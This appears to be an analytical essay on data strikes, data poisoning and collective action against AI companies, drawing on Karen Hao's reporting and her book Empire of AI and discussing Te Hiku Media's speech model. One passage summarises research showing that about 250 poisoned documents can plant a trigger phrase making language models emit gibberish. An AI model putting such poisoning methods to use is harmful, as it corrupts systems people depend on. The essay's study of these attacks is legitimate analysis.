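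Success is the probability that the classifier gives the desired label to a case that carries the signal. If the classifier is as accurate as its data allow, and members can change both their data and the labels, then:

success ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α) ÷ α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label in those cases. The guarantee depends on how many examples the group supplies relative to the ordinary examples that contradict them. Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary data carries the signal and always has another label. A group supplying 1% of the data is then guaranteed about 90% success, since 1 − 0.001 × 1 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 is 0.901. If the signal is ten times as common, the guarantee for the same group falls to 1%. In 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected their analysis of less accurate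 classifiers, but the correction does not affect this case.

They tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, with a classifier that listed each person's skills. Changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés used for training, or under 0.5%, reliably controlled the result. But when participants could change the text but not the labels, they needed about 10% of the résumés that had the target label, and even then they could not consistently control the classifier's first choice. The harder condition is probably closer to what workers would face, because platforms often assign the labels.

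In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a similar result for large language models. About 250 documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, even though the largest models had learned from far more text than the smallest.

The theory suggests why the number hardly grew. If almost no ordinary text contains the phrase, adding more ordinary text adds almost nothing that contradicts the planted examples. To make a whole product worse, though, a campaign would have to outweigh good data on a huge range of subjects, and the amount of good data grows with the training set. An attack that works with 250 documents is therefore a serious security problem, but it doesn't follow that 250 protesters could make a chatbot worse for its users.

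Later work considers several groups acting at once, as real movements usually do. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, started from the premise that individuals cannot move such large systems alone. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the formula above by subtracting a penalty for competition. The penalty grows when other groups use overlapping signals to seek different labels, but not when they seek the same label. A campaign may therefore fail because its allies are badly coordinated. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) lets each group calculate its guarantee with only partial knowledge of what the others are doing. Its experiments used synthetic and US census data, so the theory has not yet been tested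 on a working commercial platform.

### WhatsApp, Google and QuitGPT

Hao offered two possible examples of data leverage from early 2021. In the first, Facebook announced in January that its messaging service WhatsApp would share data with the rest of the company. Millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts and moved to competitors such as Signal and Telegram, and Facebook postponed the change.

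The protest led WhatsApp to delay its new policy, but the company put it into effect that May. Missing training data probably had little to do with the delay. When people leave a messaging service, the company loses their attention and often their friends as well, which is a threat whether or not it uses AI. Signal also collects almost no data about its users, so people who moved there were hardly contributing data to a competitor.

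The second example was Google's announcement, in the week of Hao's article, that it would stop tracking individuals across the web to target ads. Vincent told Hao that tools like AdNauseam might have contributed by making Google's algorithms less effective, but that the change might also be mere rebranding. Google had tied the promise to its plan to remove from its Chrome browser the third-party cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. It abandoned that plan in 2024, so the announcement turned out to be poor evidence of a lasting concession.

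AdNauseam's effect is hard to establish. Popular Science's *The Opt Out* describes an experiment in which Helen Nissenbaum and Lee McGuigan of Cornell Tech found that Google could not tell the extension's clicks from real ones. Nissenbaum helped create AdNauseam, so an independent test would help. Even if the false clicks pass as real, outsiders cannot see how much they distort Google's profiles. Such tools also have a practical weakness, because the company they target may control how people get them. Google has banned AdNauseam from the Chrome store.

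A larger campaign began in early 2026, when QuitGPT called for a boycott of OpenAI. Vincent, in *Back to the basics of data leverage* (2026), linked the public response to a dispute involving OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and US public bodies. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants, use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude seemed to be rising sharply, and the singer Katy Perry appeared to endorse switching to it. Vincent called these "pretty noisy signals".

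The 1.5 million figure comes from the campaign itself. Even if it is right, less than 1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users left. Going by the simulations, losing their data would barely affect OpenAI's models. Lost subscriptions, bad publicity and questions from employees were more plausible sources of pressure. Not everyone who switches to Claude contributes data to Anthropic, either. Vincent advises people not to let AI companies train on their chats unless they get something in return.

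He does make a good case that this kind of protest has become easier. A person who leaves a social network loses contact with friends, but chatbot users can usually export their conversations as text and continue them elsewhere. He recommends rotating between products so that switching stays easy. Companies may try to keep users with features like a chatbot's memory of past conversations, though he expects capable AI systems to help people move that information too.

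### Keeping people involved

Ali Alkhatib, then a research fellow at the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics, welcomed the idea of data leverage but told Hao that "collective action is really hard". People have to keep taking part, and someone who uses a search engine for five seconds has little reason to feel part of a lasting community.

Hardt and colleagues quantify a related problem. Suppose joining a campaign carries a burden c, members get a benefit equal to the campaign's success, and non-members get a share γ of that benefit. A self-interested person gains by joining only if success exceeds c ÷ (1 − γ). With a burden of 0.1 and non-members getting 80% of the benefit, the campaign must already be 50% successful. If non-members get 95%, the required success is 200%, which is impossible. Many of the demands Hao had in mind, such as a better privacy policy, would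 benefit every user equally, so a campaign for them has to rely on conviction or on other benefits that only members receive.

Gig workers may be easier to organise than search engine users, because they depend on one platform for income and some already build their own apps to coordinate. For the wider public, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies in which people would decide together whether to consent to a company's use of their data, instead of clicking through notices individually. An assembly could outlast any one protest, but it would need support from companies or the law. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the task to winning labour rights, which took decades.

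Alkhatib also asked whether poisoning would simply make more work for content moderators and the people who clean and label training data. The later theory does not cover this, since it measures successful changes to a model, not the hours spent undoing them. Withholding data or giving it to a competitor avoids the problem. In his 2026 essay, Vincent focuses on simple, lawful actions and calls poisoning "ethically and legally complicated".

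### What companies can do, and what deletion rights add

Companies have several defences. If they detect poisoned data, they can filter it out, and the poisoning then has no more effect than a data strike. They can also simulate strikes, using much better data than outside researchers have, to learn which groups of users they can safely ignore. Some have revised their terms of service to require people's consent to the use of their data for training.

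Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise during training so that no one person's data has much influence on the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examined how this affects collective action and found, according to Battiloro and colleagues' summary, that it can hinder a campaign's success.

AI companies can also rely less on the public by licensing data, forming partnerships, using private collections or generating synthetic data with other models. Vincent replies that this moves leverage towards data that remain scarce. General-purpose models now work in many specialised fields, and in some only a few experts can supply good examples or judge whether the answers are right. If those experts refused together, a company would have trouble replacing them. The argument is convincing for experts but applies much less to the ordinary users Hao was writing about.

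Privacy law could help those users more directly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, so strikers can withdraw past data as well as withhold new data. But a model trained before the deletion keeps what it learned unless the company retrains or deletes it. Vincent and colleagues call this "data laundering". They saw a promising precedent in a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. They also wanted laws that make it easier to transfer data between companies. Their simulations suggest that these laws could matter more than deletion rights, because a small group's data helps a new competitor far more than losing it hurts the original company.

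## What Empire of AI recommends and how it relates to the 2021 stories

The remedies in Hao's book *Empire of AI* (Penguin Press, May 2025) also include stronger privacy law, but she thinks the AI companies have taken much more than users' data. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Decolonizing the Future* that the book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, 90 of whom worked or had worked at OpenAI.

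Most of the book is a history of OpenAI. Its thesis is that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires. Hao gave four reasons for the comparison in an interview with Alessio Giussani for the Green European Journal. The companies lay claim to things that aren't theirs, such as personal data and the work of writers. They exploit the people who prepare their training data, and their products weaken the position of other workers. They influence what the public knows about AI by paying most of the researchers who study it. They describe all this as a civilising mission, claiming that humanity will reach utopia if they build advanced AI first and suffer if a rival does. Hao gave Hendrix a further reason, which was the land, energy and water that the companies' data centres need.

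### Knowledge, resources and influence

Hao does not want to abolish AI. She asks whether any given AI system concentrates power or redistributes it. The chapter-by-chapter summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki credits this question to Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers behind *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. To answer it, Hao divides power into knowledge, resources and influence. Both the wiki and Dessewffy's review of the book, *Too early to tell*, present that division as Hao's own.

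| Kind of power | What the companies hold | What Hao recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Most of the expertise, and the details of how their models work | Money for research outside the companies, independent tests of their models, and disclosure of training data and technical specifications |
| Resources | Data, labour, energy, water and capital | Labour protections, unions, updated copyright law, and disclosure of supply chains and environmental costs |
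| Influence | The public's belief that AI is magical or inevitable | Teaching people how AI works, where it fails and what its makers believe |

Disclosure appears twice because it would help different people. Researchers could check a company's claims, writers could find out whether a model had learned from their books, and a town could see how much water a data centre would use. To show what happens without independent experts, Hao describes technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, appearing before Congress in September 2023. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic there without financial ties to the industry or to groups that warn of AI catastrophe. Newfield (2025), in *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, quotes the passage.

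Hao has changed her emphasis on who should act. She told Hendrix that she used to recommend federal regulation, but that Americans could no longer rely on leadership from the top. She said they should build coalitions from below to put pressure on the companies now and give future leaders something to work with. Five months later, in a talk reported in the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us*, she again asked policymakers to act on privacy, transparency and intellectual property. She also asked human rights organisations to press for minimum wages and humane conditions for data workers, and funding agencies to support a wider range of AI research. The two positions are compatible, but in the United States her later recommendations depend on the success of the coalitions.

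### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Hao's main example of a better way to build AI is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Peter-Lucas Jones, who is Māori, runs it with Keoni Mahelona, a native Hawaiian. Hao reported on their work in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (Pulitzer Center, April 2022) and returned to it in the book's closing chapter.

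Colonisation had nearly destroyed te reo, the Māori language. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some schools beat children who spoke te reo. Māori communities later broke up as people moved to the cities, and within a generation the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12%.

Te Hiku had more than 20 years of broadcasts in te reo, and in 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their 90s. He wanted learners to be able to read a transcript as they listened, but few people knew the language well enough to write one. Speech recognition software could produce the transcripts, but it had to be trained on audio that someone had already transcribed, which Te Hiku lacked.

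The team got around this by starting with the text. They wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to record themselves reading them, which even beginners could do. Each recording therefore came with a transcript. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings, and dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed for it. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. The average was about seven and a half minutes per person, although one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases.

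English systems typically learned from thousands of hours of audio. Te Hiku used 310 hours to adapt an existing open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and its first version was 86% accurate. Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives later figures of 92% for te reo and 82% for bilingual speech. If the tests are comparable, Te Hiku has cut its error rate in te reo from 14% to 8%.

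### Who controls the recordings

Jones and Mahelona asked the community and its elders for permission before they began, and accepted recordings only from people who understood what the data was for. Contributors kept ownership of their audio. Te Hiku acts as its guardian, does not post it online, and decides on each proposed use according to Māori values.

Te Hiku also wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. To get access, an organisation must respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. When Hao wrote her article, only Te Hiku had used the licence, and it was uncertain whether a court would enforce it. But Mozilla was exploring something similar for its own collection of donated voices, which anyone could download for any purpose.

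Te Hiku bought its own computers to avoid depending on a technology giant's cloud service, but it still relies on a large company in other ways. It got its main machine at half price, and the chips and one of its software toolkits come from Nvidia, which describes the project on its own blog (Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*). The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that a New Zealand ministry is also funding Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year project to help smaller Indigenous communities build language tools. That makes Te Hiku a better example than Gebru's institute, DAIR, of the government funding that Hao called for in January 2021.

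This may be hard for other communities to copy. Te reo resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, so tools made for English transfer fairly well. There are also enough Māori to supply recordings and data scientists. The language of the Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, has about a dozen speakers left, and one of its words can express a whole English sentence. Languages closely related to te reo have better prospects. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from the te reo data and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings.

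### What Hao kept from 2021

Hao traces the book's thesis to 2019, when she began noticing companies from rich countries going to poorer ones for cheap labour or poorly protected data. She told Hendrix that she first set out the argument in a series called AI Colonialism, which she dated to 2021, though the Te Hiku article is from April 2022. The book's argument therefore clearly developed from that series. Only her general remark that everything she had ever reported went into the book links it to the three 2021 stories, so what they share with it is better called a similarity than an influence.

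The book is most similar to the 2021 stories on research funding. In her January 2021 list and her June feature, Hao objected to the companies' hold on science. In the book, she asks for more money to produce knowledge "outside the empire" and presents DAIR as a model. She has since added a condition, telling Giussani that governments should fund researchers and entrepreneurs but also give the rest of society a say, because otherwise a small technical elite would still be in charge.

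Hao has moved further on open development. BigScience, the subject of her May 2021 story, released BLOOM, a very large model that anyone could study. She still wants outsiders to be able to inspect and build on models. Mike Hoolboom's *AI (August 2025)* (2025), a reader's notes on the book, records her point that restricting access to model weights protects the tech giants from smaller developers. But BLOOM was an attempt to copy Silicon Valley's large-scale approach, and in February 2026 she told the AI Now Institute that countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to do that.

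Te Hiku also complicates the case for openness. It has let some data scientists go because, as Jones told Hao, they "just want access to our data". Hao wrote that the free-wheeling culture of open source is often at odds with a community's control of its data. Big Tech can also use any dataset that is open to everyone. Yet Te Hiku's first model existed only because Mozilla had given away its own model. Hao's position makes sense if companies with power over the public must disclose more and vulnerable communities may disclose less, but someone would have to decide who belongs in which group.

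Hao still recommends collective refusal, but in a looser form. She told Hendrix that people should stop handing over data for nothing, and she praised artists who "glaze" their pictures, altering them before posting so that models learn the wrong things. These tactics resemble the data strikes and data poisoning in her March 2021 article. The article's third tactic, giving data to a competitor, has no direct equivalent, although the Māori volunteers did something close to it when they gave voice recordings to an organisation they trusted. Hao also supports an ordinary boycott by anyone who can do without AI tools, and does not use them herself. She cites the fashion industry as a precedent, because consumers, workers and governments forced some improvement there after learning how factories made clothes.

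### Labour and data centres

The book's largest additions concern people and places that barely appear in the three 2021 stories. Gebru had asked for labour protection for ethics researchers inside technology companies, and Hao extends the demand to the people who label and filter training data. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month for a contractor in Kenya so that OpenAI could build a filter. He later became an organiser for the African Content Moderators Union. Hao also describes the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project led by Milagros Miceli that pays such workers to research their own industry.

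Hao treats data, labour, land, energy and water as points where the public can resist, because AI companies need them all but do not own most of them. In Chile, she met volunteers who had spent years opposing a Google data centre that would have drawn on a public water source during a drought. Google sent representatives who spoke only English. Dessewffy writes that the residents' opposition eventually led to the plan's rejection.

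### Small models or general ones

Hao's preference for small, specialised models is the most disputed of her recommendations. She argues that a country without Silicon Valley's money can afford a small model, and that its developers can ask each contributor for permission, as Te Hiku did. They can also know what the training data contains, so they do not need thousands of people to read abusive text to filter it out. She also argues that the community that uses the model can govern it. Hao told the AI Now Institute that Climate Change AI, a nonprofit, had documented many useful systems of this kind, including some that help electricity grids use renewable energy and others that reduce the energy demand of buildings.

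Neon Vagabond's pseudonymous post *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* argues in reply that a model does not have to be small to be fair. It draws on Hao's own interviews for support. Oskarina Fuentes, a refugee who labelled data for the company Appen, did not dislike the work itself but wanted a full-time contract, a manager she could talk to, a steady salary and health care. A Kenyan worker named Winnie enjoyed writing and ranking chatbot answers and hoped the job would come back. Better contracts would help both women whatever the size of the model. This is a good answer on labour, but it leaves open the question of consent, since nobody can ask permission of everyone whose writing is on the internet.

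The blogger also thinks small models usually work less well. For example, the blogger writes that general models trained on both pictures and language read the text in an image better and more cheaply than systems built for that task. One example does not show that general models are better at every task, but it is a reason not to assume that a specialised task needs a specialised model. Hao's case is stronger where it does not depend on performance.

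Minority languages are one such place. According to the book, as Hoolboom records, GPT-4 supported 0.2% of the world's 7,000 languages, or about 14. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might transcribe te reo very well. But Māori speakers would then depend on a company that could change the price, drop the language or use their recordings for something else. A compromise would be to adapt an open-weight general model on local machines. This would use the strengths of a large model and keep a community's new recordings under its control, but it would do nothing for the people whose data trained the original.

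### Whether the remedies could work

Newfield agrees with most of Hao's proposals but writes that they are "crammed in at the end". He thinks her call for public education would require publicly funded colleges that teach culture and technology together, and taxes that redirect some of the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI each year.

Dessewffy is more doubtful. He argues that independent research will stay marginal as long as it cannot match the companies' scale, and that Hao asks institutions to redistribute power after explaining why they are unlikely to. He calls her proposals "less a concrete program of action than a moral compass". He also points out that the poverty of many data workers predates AI, and that for some Venezuelans data work was a way to survive when their economy collapsed. Rules for AI companies could raise these workers' pay but would not give them other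 jobs to choose from.

He also objects that most users see AI as a convenience, not a political issue. People who live near a planned data centre may see it differently. The Chilean volunteers handed out pamphlets and flyers, held community meetings and kept going for years, and Hao told Hendrix that people around the world were resisting data centres in the same way. But the Chileans were protecting their water, and most chatbot users have no such immediate reason to organise.

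Local campaigns of this kind fit Hao's advice to organise from below. They can give residents power over where a company builds, which is much less than a say in what its models do or whose data they use. A company that loses in one town can also try another with less resistance. Hao's answer is for communities in different countries to work together, because each sees only its own part of the supply chain while the companies can see all of it.
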